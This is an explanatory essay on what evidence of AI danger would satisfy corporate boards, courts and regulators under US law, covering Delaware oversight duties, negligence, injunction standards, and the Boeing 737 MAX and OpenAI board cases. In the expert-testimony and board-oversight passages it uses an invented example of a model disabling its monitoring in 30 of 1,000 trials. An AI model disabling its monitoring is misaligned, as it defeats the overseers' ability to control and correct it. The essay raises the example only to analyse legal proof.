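# What evidence of AI danger would persuade a corporate board or a court

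## What boards, courts and regulators need to be shown

Several companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) have said publicly that it could do enormous harm, including killing large numbers of people. Some of their own employees and many outside critics agree. Most of this harm has not happened, so nobody can prove it as they would a past event. Company directors must still decide whether to spend money or give up revenue in response, judges whether to order a company to pay or to stop, and regulators whether to write a rule. American law, which governs many of the leading companies, sets each of them a different test, so evidence that is more than enough for a board can be useless in court.

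Very different evidence is needed to permit directors to act on an AI danger, to oblige them to act, and to let an outsider force them to act. Arguments about AI danger and the law often fail to separate the three. A board may give up a profitable product because of a careful internal memo. An outsider who wants a federal judge to take the same product off the market before anyone gets hurt generally has to show that serious harm is likely.

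### Directors who choose caution

Directors owe the company and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty. Delaware's judges have done most to define that duty because many large American companies incorporate there. They start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that courts will not second-guess an informed decision that directors made in good faith and without a conflict of interest. A stockholder who claims the directors were careless must show gross negligence, which in Delaware means something close to recklessness.

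A judge applying that test examines how the directors reached their decision, not whether the danger was real. The judge asks whether they gathered the important information reasonably available and whether any of them stood to gain personally. A board that delays a product because of a warning has the same protection whether the warning turns out to be right or wrong.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must aim at long-term value for stockholders, and may weigh other people's interests only as a means to that end. In practice, a board can usually connect safety to stockholder value through lawsuits, reputation or customers' trust. That connection is weaker when most of the harm would fall on strangers and the company would never pay for it.

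Public benefit corporations loosen that limit. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Delaware first authorized them in 2013, and *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a 2026 note from the law firm Weil, counts nearly two dozen that are publicly traded or plan to be. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is the company through which OpenAI does business. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute, in the subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations*, sets out the duty to balance these interests and gives directors who do so generous protection. A director satisfies the duty by making an informed decision, with no personal stake in it, that at least some person of "ordinary, sound judgment" would approve.

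A July 2026 ruling shows how generous this is. MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, needed cash quickly. Two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that would raise their holding from about a quarter of the stock to nearly 85%. Stockholders owning more than half the company objected and asked for a vote, but never got one. A committee of three independent directors hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for other offers and approved the deal. Vice Chancellor Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.*, dismissed the stockholders' suit before trial. The stockholders had conceded that the directors were disinterested and that they had no facts showing gross negligence. To show that no sensible person would have approved the deal, they would have needed something like proof that the company got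 nothing in return.

Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) describes section 365 as a statutory business judgment rule, which seems right. Cook left open whether a court should apply a stricter test, asking if the directors acted reasonably, when control of a company changes hands. A decision to delay an AI model involves no change of control, so the more lenient business judgment rule probably applies, though Delaware judges have written little about public benefit corporations so far.

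The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) advises directors of public benefit corporations to keep a clear record that they considered the relevant interests. The MPower directors won without producing one. When the stockholders complained that no record showed any balancing, Cook answered that the burden was theirs and that they had not used their statutory right to inspect the company's books. The next group of plaintiffs will presumably use it, and if they find minutes that never mention the public purpose, they will have the start of a case.

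The protection also covers a board that hears a warning about a dangerous model, studies it and releases the model anyway, because that is an informed choice too. Public benefit status gives directors much more freedom to act on a danger, but it adds very little obligation to do so. Under these provisions of the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to the outsiders whose interests they weigh. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing, and only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A person whom an AI system might injure has no claim under these provisions.

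### When a danger obliges a company to act

Delaware directors have an oversight duty, which requires them to try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious risks and to respond to what is reported. The corporate lawyer Patrick Meson explains in an article on boards and AI that directors breach this duty only if they act in bad faith, so negligence is not enough. Many company charters also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a director who honestly misjudges a danger rarely pays damages personally.

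The company itself is in a different position. If it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers a foreseeable injury as a result, the injured person can sue it for negligence. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with no attendant aboard and sank. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent when

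B < P × L.

Judges and juries rarely do the calculation explicitly, and many scholars doubt that it captures everything people mean by reasonable care. It is still the clearest explanation of why a small chance of a huge loss can create a duty.

In a hypothetical case, an AI company is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of causing a $500 billion loss, most of it to other people. The expected loss is 0.02 × $500 billion, or $10 billion. A $2 billion precaution would remove the danger completely. Because the precaution costs less than the expected loss, omitting it is negligent by Hand's formula, even though there is a 98% chance that the loss would not occur without it.

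The precaution would still be worth its cost at any probability above 0.4%, which is $2 billion divided by $500 billion. So an injured plaintiff would only need to show that the chance was above 0.4%, not that it was 2%. The company has a good reply if the precaution works badly. If it would cut the risk only from 2% to 1.7%, it would prevent $1.5 billion in expected losses at a cost of $2 billion, and the formula would not require it. Evidence that a safeguard works can therefore matter as much as evidence that the danger exists.

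The company's legal form also matters in this example. Suppose the company is worth $80 billion. Its stockholders cannot lose more than that, so to them the precaution is worth at most 2% of $80 billion, or $1.6 billion, and it costs $2 billion. Directors of an ordinary corporation who considered only the stockholders' gains and losses would reject the precaution. They could still justify the spending as compliance with a legal duty of care, because a corporation must pursue profit within the law. Directors of a public benefit corporation can also count the other $420 billion in losses, which the stockholders would not bear.

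Negligence law offers limited protection against catastrophe because people normally sue after the harm is done. A company worth $80 billion cannot pay a $500 billion judgment, and after a bad enough disaster there may be no functioning court to award one.

### Proof in a civil court

The standard of proof is how sure a judge or jury must be before treating a fact as established. In most civil cases, the fact must be "more likely than not," meaning a probability above 50%. Some claims need "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a higher standard. The side with the burden of proof, usually the one suing, loses if the evidence is too weak to decide.

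The standard of proof is how sure a court must be of a claim, which is separate from the probability of the harm. A court can be 90% sure, for example, that a risk was 2%. In the invented case, the injured plaintiff has to show that, more likely than not, a risk above 0.4% existed and a reasonable company would have recognized it. The plaintiff does not have to show that catastrophe was more likely than not when the company released the model.

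Expert disagreement makes this harder. Suppose instead that one group of experts puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 4%, and the board thinks the lower estimate is 60% likely to be right and the higher one 40%. It can weight the estimates by those odds, getting a 1.66% risk and an expected loss of $8.3 billion, which justifies buying the precaution. A juror with the same opinions who asks which group is probably right will choose the lower estimate. The expected loss is then only $500 million, and the company wins. The plaintiff's lawyer should object that the juror has asked about the wrong fact. Negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have believed at the time, and a reasonable company facing divided experts would also have averaged the estimates. That seems the better argument, but a lawyer would have to make it explicitly, and it might not work.

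Expert testimony must also be admissible. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side offering an expert must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. The rule reflects *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for screening scientific testimony. The Court suggested that they ask whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method produces errors and whether the field generally accepts it. California's state courts have their own version of this screening, which also lets judges exclude speculative opinions.

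A forecast that advanced AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe does badly on most of those questions. Nobody can measure the forecaster's error rate, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check forecasts against. A repeatable experiment does much better. If an engineer testifies that a particular model disabled its monitoring in 30 of 1,000 trials (again an invented figure), the other side's engineers can rerun the test. The engineer would still have to connect those 30 trials to a catastrophe, and judges may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide.

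Boards can rely on expert opinion that no judge has screened. Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on officers and on experts they have chosen with reasonable care, even when an expert offers an informed guess that a trial judge would keep from a jury.

### Forcing a company to stop

An outsider who wants to prevent a harm asks a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. A full trial can take years, so the important order is often a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is pending.

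A plaintiff must first have standing, meaning a sufficient injury or other legal entitlement to sue. In federal court, a future injury counts only if it is "certainly impending" or, in another of the Supreme Court's phrasings, if there is a substantial risk of it. A small probability for each person can sometimes be enough. In a 2006 suit over methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, the federal appeals court in Washington accepted an estimate that two to four of an environmental group's roughly half a million members would develop skin cancer. Each member's risk was tiny, but at least one member was almost sure to fall ill. The risk of an AI catastrophe does not add up across members in this way, because the catastrophe would harm everyone at once. If its probability is 2%, there is a 98% chance that no member is harmed, however large the group is.

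A plaintiff with standing who seeks a preliminary injunction must then satisfy the test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Environmental groups had sued the Navy over sonar training off southern California, which they said injured whales and dolphins. The lower courts had limited the training, reasoning that a plaintiff with a strong legal claim needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court held that this standard was too lenient. A plaintiff must show that it is likely to succeed on its legal claim, that irreparable harm is likely without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the injunction would serve the public interest.

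The hypothetical 2% risk does not meet the "likely" standard, even though ignoring it would be negligent. A person could lose the motion despite being right about the danger, the cost of the precaution and the unreasonableness of the company's behavior.

The rule people take from *Winter* does not fully explain its outcome. The trial judge had found harm to marine life nearly certain, and the Navy's own assessment, as the appeals court read it, predicted 564 physical injuries to marine mammals. The U.S. Supreme Court vacated the two disputed limits mainly because it thought the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed any such harm. It accepted officers' predictions that the limits would damage training, although the Navy had never trained under them, and remarked that such predictions are nearly always speculative. It did not give the predictions of harm to the whales the same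 leeway. Much of that was deference to military judgment, which a private AI company could not claim, though a government that took its side might.

The majority also found it relevant that the Navy had trained there for 40 years and was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment." A lawyer trying to stop an AI system would quote that line, but it offers weak support because it comes from a passage about a statute that requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. Justice Ginsburg wrote in dissent that courts had long used a sliding scale, on which a very strong legal claim can make up for a lower likelihood of harm, and that she did not read the majority opinion as abolishing it.

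Federal courts in the western states, including California, still use a version of the scale. A plaintiff there who raises only "serious questions" on the law can win a preliminary injunction if the hardships tip sharply in the plaintiff's favor. The plaintiff must still show that irreparable harm is likely, so the scale does not help with a 2% risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) applied these rules to an AI company, in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. Musk and his company xAI alleged, among much else, that OpenAI had told its investors not to fund competitors. Their main evidence was three newspaper articles. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could consider hearsay at that early stage, but she gave the articles little weight and noted that xAI had not produced one investor to confirm the story. A complaint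 about people serving both OpenAI and Microsoft failed for lack of standing, because the overlaps had ended months earlier and only speculation suggested they would resume. On the claim that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust by moving toward profit, she thought the harm would be irreparable if a trust existed, but she called its existence a "toss-up," which was not enough to show likely success.

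California's own courts instead weigh two factors: the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The California Court of Appeal (2023) explained in a dispute over a water pipeline that a plaintiff who shows more on one factor can show less on the other. The court also held that harm to the public interest counts, at least in suits under the state's environmental review law.

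The larger difference appears when the government sues. Imperial County licensed a company to run a hazardous waste site for geothermal and pesticide waste, then found that about two-thirds of what arrived over two months came from other industries. Chief Justice Bird (1983), in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, upheld an order stopping the unauthorized waste. She wrote that when a law specifically provides for injunctions and a public body will probably prove a violation, a court should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can respond by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then weighs the actual harms. The waste company's lost revenue was not enough to show such harm. The county did not have to prove that the waste had hurt anyone or probably would.

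This matters for AI because of California's Unfair Competition Law, a statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its section on remedies, the California Business and Professions Code's *Injunctive relief*, lets a court restrain anyone who engages or "proposes to engage" in such a practice. A private plaintiff must have suffered an injury and lost money or property, as Justice Evans (2023) restated in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.*, but the Attorney General can sue without any such loss. In 2020 the state won a preliminary injunction against Uber and Lyft for treating drivers as contractors, as the California Court of Appeal's *In re Uber Technologies Wage and Hour Cases* recounts. If the Attorney General could show that an AI company was probably breaking a safety statute, the presumption would favor the state whether the chance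 of catastrophe was 2% or 0.2%. Winning an injunction would be much harder without a broken law to point to.

### What a regulator has to find

Regulators can act before anyone is hurt, and courts review their decisions less strictly than they review a plaintiff's evidence. A federal judge usually asks whether the agency examined the relevant evidence and gave a rational explanation for its choice, and does not decide afresh whether a chemical or a machine is dangerous. A choice that fails this test is "arbitrary" or "capricious." Some statutes instead require "substantial evidence," meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if another would not. The Supreme Court said in 1983, in a case about nuclear waste, that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Since 2024 judges have decided for themselves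 what a statute means, so they defer to an agency much more on the facts than on the extent of its powers.

The evidence an agency needs then depends on which fact the legislature told it to find. Some statutes are demanding and require, for example, a "significant" risk. California's environmental review law requires very little at the outset. An agency must prepare a full report on a project if substantial evidence supports a fair argument that the project *may* do significant environmental damage, a threshold the California Court of Appeal describes as low. The hypothetical 2% risk would be too small for a federal injunction, which requires proof that the harm is likely. Under a statute that required a regulator to act on any risk above 1%, the same evidence could be enough, because the regulator would only have to show the size of the risk.

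## Boeing's 737 MAX and the duty of directors to heed warnings

Delaware directors are rarely held liable for honestly misjudging a danger. They are more likely to be liable if they set up no way to learn of it, or learned of it and did nothing. Boeing's directors faced both accusations in a stockholder suit after two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Such suits seldom survive a motion to dismiss, when a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. The Boeing suit survived and settled for $237.5 million.

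### Why carelessness is not enough

Lawyers often call directors' duty of oversight the Caremark duty, after a health care company that paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who sent it patients. Caremark's stockholders sued its directors, and Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in 1996. In his opinion, he wrote that a board must try in good faith to make sure that information about serious problems reaches it. An older precedent had let directors trust their employees until something made them suspicious.

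The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's view in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about the bank AmSouth. The bank had incurred $50 million in fines and civil penalties for allegedly failing to meet its reporting obligations (Gibson Dunn, 2006). The court said directors could be liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Delaware judges now call the first an information-systems claim. They call the second a red-flags claim when directors disregarded a red flag, a warning that reached them and that they could not in good faith ignore.

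Either claim requires that the directors knew "that they were not discharging their fiduciary obligations," a requirement that Cleary Gottlieb welcomes in *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable*. AmSouth's directors did have a system, and according to Mayer Brown (2019), no red flags had alerted them to wrongdoing. The court did not hold them personally liable for what employees had failed to report.

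The requirement of bad faith comes partly from the rules for derivative suits, in which stockholders sue on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. Directors normally decide whether the company should sue anyone, including themselves. To take that decision away from them, stockholders must allege specific facts showing that at least half the board could not make it impartially, usually because those directors would probably be personally liable. But the charter clauses that protect careless directors usually cover even gross carelessness, so stockholders usually have to allege bad faith, which Delaware law treats as disloyalty and no charter can excuse.

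Another worry is hindsight, since after almost any disaster somebody can find a memo that predicted it. If missing one memo were enough to make directors liable, they would be insuring the company against bad luck, and sensible people might refuse to serve.

For years, stockholders almost never succeeded with these claims. That began to change after a 2015 outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, at the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Three people died, and the company recalled everything it made and laid off over a third of its workers. A stockholder sued the directors, but the trial judge dismissed the suit, reasoning that Blue Bell had safety controls and that the stockholder was really objecting to how badly they had worked. In *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) reversed the dismissal. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular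 process for discussing it and no rule about when managers should bring reports to the directors. It also alleged that managers received warnings during a crucial period and that the board heard nothing important about them.

Strine emphasized that Blue Bell made a single product, which it could sell only if customers trusted it to be safe. Lawyers took up his phrase for such risks, "mission critical," as in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). Stockholders still have to show bad faith when a risk is mission critical, but a judge can infer it more easily. A director might honestly forget to ask about a minor subsidiary's paperwork, but it is hard to believe that an ice cream company's directors simply never thought about whether the ice cream was safe. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from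 Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, observes that Delaware judges have not given a clear test for which risks qualify.

### What Boeing's board did before and after the first crash

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position tended to pitch the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and a false reading from that sensor could cause the software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had told pilots very little about MCAS. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157.

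In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn ruled on the directors' motion to dismiss *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. She acknowledged that the dead and their families were the primary victims, but the case before her concerned "another set of victims," Boeing and its stockholders, who had lost billions of dollars. She had to accept the stockholders' specific allegations as true, and no trial ever tested them. However, many came from Boeing's own board papers, which the stockholders had obtained through their right to inspect company records.

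According to those allegations, no board committee was directly responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee handled risk, but mostly financial risk. Safety was not a regular item at board meetings, and no rule required managers to report on it. They reported when they chose to, usually with good news or information about production and strategy. Some managers knew of safety concerns that never reached the directors.

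Boeing's lawyers could point to a large engineering staff and constant supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Zurn did not think this was a substitute for board oversight, and she allowed the information-systems claim to go ahead. She also relied on interviews in which David Calhoun, then the lead director, said the board had met quickly after the Lion Air crash and considered grounding the plane. She found it reasonable to infer from the board papers that this was false, and that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

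The red-flags claim concerned the months between the crashes. By mid-November 2018 the FAA had issued an emergency order warning that a faulty sensor could force the nose down, and newspapers had reported that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, assured the directors that the plane was safe. They first met about the first crash by telephone on November 23, more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. According to the complaint, they treated it mainly as a publicity and litigation problem. In February 2019, the month before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, they considered an internal investigation and decided to wait until regulators had finished theirs.

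Zurn held that the Lion Air crash was a red flag that the board ignored. She upheld both the red-flags claim and the information-systems claim against the same directors, though Harvard's ethics center calls the two mutually exclusive. Both could be true if the board had no proper system before October 2018 and then ignored a warning that reached it anyway.

A new airliner had crashed, the investigation pointed to a particular piece of software, and planes with the same software were carrying passengers every day. Those facts put the directors on notice and were specific enough to require them to do more than accept the chief executive's assurances. An FAA analysis from December 2018, which a congressional committee published a year later, forecast about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing left the software alone, but Zurn's conclusion did not depend on any such number.

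Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the stockholders had not adequately explained why the board could not decide whether to sue the officers. She also dismissed a claim about the pay Muilenburg kept when he left. In the settlement, the directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million to Boeing, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. The victims' families received none of the money, although they had claims of their own. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety and to appoint an ombudsperson to whom some employees could take concerns.

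The board created a safety committee in 2019, but in January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in midair because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. A board can meet its oversight duty even if the company makes unsafe planes.

### Applying the duty to companies that build frontier AI

An AI developer's directors would find it hard to deny that safety is central to the business. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to making highly capable AI safe. Since 2023, Anthropic has published a policy that sets capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that trigger stronger safeguards. The heads of both companies and of Google DeepMind signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Boeing's directors could at least have said that they regarded safety as a matter for engineers, but a director whose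 chief executive has publicly warned of extinction could not plausibly claim that the subject never came up.

OpenAI and Anthropic also resemble Blue Bell in depending on one kind of product, unlike Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to researchers at the Safra Center for Ethics, the companies where an oversight claim might succeed include those for which AI is "the very essence" of the business.

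An information-systems claim would probably still fail against a company that had made even a modest effort. OpenAI created a board committee on safety and security in 2024 and later gave it the power to delay a model's release, which is more than Boeing had. A suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, showed how little is enough. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's updates, exposing up to 18,000 of its customers. The stockholders alleged that one committee had heard one briefing on cybersecurity, in February 2019, and that the full board had not discussed the subject for more than two years before the attack was discovered in December 2020. SolarWinds had even used the password "solarwinds123." In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted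 that cybersecurity is mission critical for online service providers, but he dismissed the suit because the directors had a minimal reporting system and the stockholders had not identified red flags serious enough to imply bad faith.

Glasscock's other reason is a bigger obstacle for a suit about AI. He wrote that successful oversight claims had historically involved a company that broke "positive law," meaning a statute or regulation. SolarWinds had not broken any. It was the victim of a crime, and how much to spend on preventing crime is a business decision. He left some room for liability in an "extreme hypothetical," and the Harvard researchers think AI might present one. That is possible, but a plaintiff would be asking a judge to go further than the court did in the Boeing case, where the FAA closely regulated the company's planes.

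Warnings about the future are especially weak as red flags. After the 2008 financial crisis, stockholders of Citigroup sued its directors for ignoring signs of trouble in the housing market, including falling prices, failing lenders and a newspaper column by the economist Paul Krugman. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims in 2009, writing that the duty does not make directors liable for a "failure to predict the future." The warnings were right, and Citigroup lost tens of billions of dollars, but they concerned the direction of a market and contained no evidence that anyone at Citigroup was breaking the law. A public letter from AI researchers estimating a 2% chance of catastrophe looks much more like Krugman's column than like the Lion Air crash, because it is a forecast and the crash was an actual accident involving the company's own product.

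A worrying internal test would be somewhere in between. Suppose the board learns that a model disabled its monitoring in 30 of 1,000 trials, the invented result from the discussion of expert testimony. If no law or company commitment covers such behavior, the directors can treat it as a business risk and will probably avoid liability if they consider it honestly. The result would matter much more if the company's published safety framework forbade releasing such a model. California has required the largest frontier developers to follow their published frameworks since January 2026. Directors who knew about the result, understood the commitment and allowed the release anyway would be letting the company break the law, and oversight claims have traditionally succeeded in that situation. A stockholder would then have to prove what the company promised and what the directors knew, but not the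 probability of catastrophe.

Stockholders of Clovis Oncology, a drug company with nothing yet on the market, sued its directors over a technical measurement. The company depended heavily on a lung cancer drug, and the rules of the clinical trial counted a patient's improvement only after a later scan confirmed it. The stockholders alleged that the directors saw reports showing that managers were also counting unconfirmed improvements, which made the drug look better than it was. In 2019 the Court of Chancery let the red-flags claim proceed and said that a board must oversee mission-critical regulatory compliance more rigorously. An AI company's directors could face a similar claim, even without proof that the model was dangerous, if they knew that staff had departed from a required safety test and reported that the model had passed.

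A plaintiff also has to connect the failure to a loss suffered by the company. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta stockholder argued that the company's directors should consider the damage its business did to the rest of the economy, because he owned shares in many other companies. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster rejected the argument because directors of an ordinary corporation owe their duties to the company and to its stockholders as investors in that company. If an AI system did $500 billion of damage and the company bore $80 billion of it, an oversight suit could recover at most the $80 billion, and the money would go to the company. If other people bore the whole loss, stockholders would have no damages to claim.

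Public benefit status does not solve this problem, even if a stockholder argues that a company founded to make AI safe fails at its own purpose when it endangers the public. Under Delaware's statute, a director with no conflict of interest does not act in bad faith merely by balancing the interests badly, unless the charter says otherwise.

Meta, which builds large AI models, has already faced an oversight suit over user privacy. Its stockholders alleged that directors had let the company violate a 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission. The defendants settled for $190 million in 2025, after the trial had begun. The stockholders could point to the order and to a $5 billion fine that Meta had paid, so they did not have to convince anyone that a new kind of danger was real.

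Recent scholarship on oversight and AI often concerns companies that use AI to detect fraud, security breaches or legal violations, rather than companies that develop it. Pierluigi Matera's *Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) argues that AI leaves the legal standard for these companies unchanged but alters the evidence of good faith. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that the software never gave, but they can ignore signs that the software is failing. His examples, in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, include a falling number of alerts and a mismatch between the software's results and whistleblowers' complaints. The argument applies to a frontier developer insofar as it uses AI to monitor its own models. If engineers told the board that the monitor missed many of the violations they had planted to test it, a month without alerts would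 be weak evidence that the models had committed no violations. Matera's argument does not settle whether directors must treat the models themselves as a mission-critical risk.

Officers, such as a head of safety or security, are the people most likely to see evidence of danger first. Laster (2023), in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, held for the first time that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. The defendant was McDonald's head of human resources, whom stockholders accused of ignoring sexual harassment at the company and committing it himself. Officers must try in good faith to collect information about their own areas and report red flags upward. An officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot dismiss it as "not in my area." As with directors, liability requires bad faith. Under this rule, a safety chief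 at an AI company would be in serious trouble for hiding a test result that the law required the company to report, but not for honestly misreading it.

About five weeks later, Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors (Goodwin, 2023). The stockholders had adequately alleged that warnings reached the board, but the board's records showed that it had responded by working with management on new policies and training. The response did not have to be a good one, so Boeing's directors might have escaped the red-flags claim if they had ordered a serious investigation of MCAS in November 2018, even if the investigators had wrongly concluded that the plane could keep flying.

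## OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman and the trial that followed

OpenAI's directors fired their chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, after they stopped believing him. Boeing's directors, by contrast, had got into legal trouble for accepting their chief executive's assurances. OpenAI's board had the power to fire Altman without first proving anything to anyone. Five days later he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board.

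OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit company to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The board's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can, benefits all of humanity. By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, company president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders who held no shares in it. The bylaws let a majority remove a director without warning or a formal meeting, so Sutskever and the three outsiders had just enough votes to remove Altman.

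### What the directors had and what they disclosed

The most detailed evidence came from Sutskever. At the board's request, he and others compiled about 70 pages of annotated internal messages, documents and photos, which The New Yorker described in April 2026. The pages contained accusations that Altman had consistently lied to senior managers and the board, particularly about safety. Sutskever later testified that much of the material had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had believed her accounts without checking them firsthand.

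In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had misinformed directors about the few formal safety processes the company had. She also said that two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman and supplied screenshots to support their complaints.

A judge would have kept some of this from a jury as hearsay, but directors may rely in good faith on what a company's officers tell them. The directors had evidence that they could not trust what Altman told them. None of it showed that an OpenAI model was dangerous, but evidence that a chief executive can't be trusted may matter more to a board than any single test result, because directors learn most of what they know about a company from its managers.

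OpenAI (2023) publicly explained the dismissal in one sentence, saying that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work. The announcement gave no examples.

Toner later explained that the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers beforehand because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. Altman learned of the decision a few minutes before it took effect, and Microsoft, which had invested about $10 billion, had little more notice. The directors may have stayed silent after his removal for a different reason, to protect their sources, since Toner also said that many employees feared retaliation. Murati would have been especially exposed, because she had supplied much of the evidence and had just become interim chief executive.

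OpenAI soon told employees in an internal memo that the board had not dismissed Altman for "malfeasance." Journalists reported that before the dismissal, researchers had warned the board about Q*, a project on mathematical reasoning, although the system reportedly did only grade-school math. Emmett Shear, who replaced Murati after two days, denied that the board had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

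Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reports that Brockman resigned within hours. Three senior researchers followed. By November 20, 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Microsoft made the threat believable by offering Altman, Brockman and their colleagues jobs in a new research group. Sutskever also signed the letter and publicly apologized for his part in the firing.

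Most of the people who signed had not seen the directors' evidence, so the letter is a poor measure of how strong that evidence was. Many also had money at stake, because Altman's removal threatened a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. Still, the directors had given employees no reason to put the board's judgment ahead of Altman's leadership or their own finances. Employees and investors did not have to start with a presumption in the directors' favor, as a Delaware judge would have.

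Altman returned under a deal that kept only D'Angelo from the old board. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined them. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman agreed to an investigation.

### What WilmerHale found about safety

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. OpenAI published a short summary of the findings in March 2024.

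WilmerHale found that the directors' public statement had accurately described their decision and their reasons. They had thought firing Altman would ease problems in management and had not expected it to destabilize the company. Taylor also told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero. But WilmerHale criticized the directors for acting quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to answer.

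WilmerHale's lawyers concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) took this to mean that the board should not have fired him, but WilmerHale did not say that. The directors' evidence could have been strong enough to permit the dismissal without requiring it. Acting without a full inquiry would probably not have amounted to gross negligence, since the directors had documents, complaints from executives and legal advice.

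WilmerHale found that the board fired Altman because of a loss of trust. It found that the decision did not result from concerns about "product safety or security", the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances or what it had told investors and customers. This is strong evidence against the theory that the board had discovered a dangerous model and fired Altman to stop it.

WilmerHale's finding is less clearly at odds with Toner's account. She complained that Altman had been dishonest with the board, and gave his description of safety processes as one example. WilmerHale could reasonably classify that as a trust problem, but a director who relied on the description to judge whether a model was ready for release could just as reasonably call it a safety problem.

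Outsiders cannot tell how the lawyers handled such overlaps, because OpenAI released only the summary. The New Yorker reported that nobody released a written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors received oral briefings on the details, but a person involved disputed that. The review was much more thorough than the old board's inquiry, but it too gave the public a conclusion with very little of the evidence for it.

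### What the court decided in *Musk v. OpenAI*

More of the evidence came out because of a lawsuit Elon Musk brought over a different issue. Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it about $38 million by most accounts, and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, a year after starting a competitor, xAI. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had taken his money on the promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit working for the public, and had then built an enormous business and enriched themselves.

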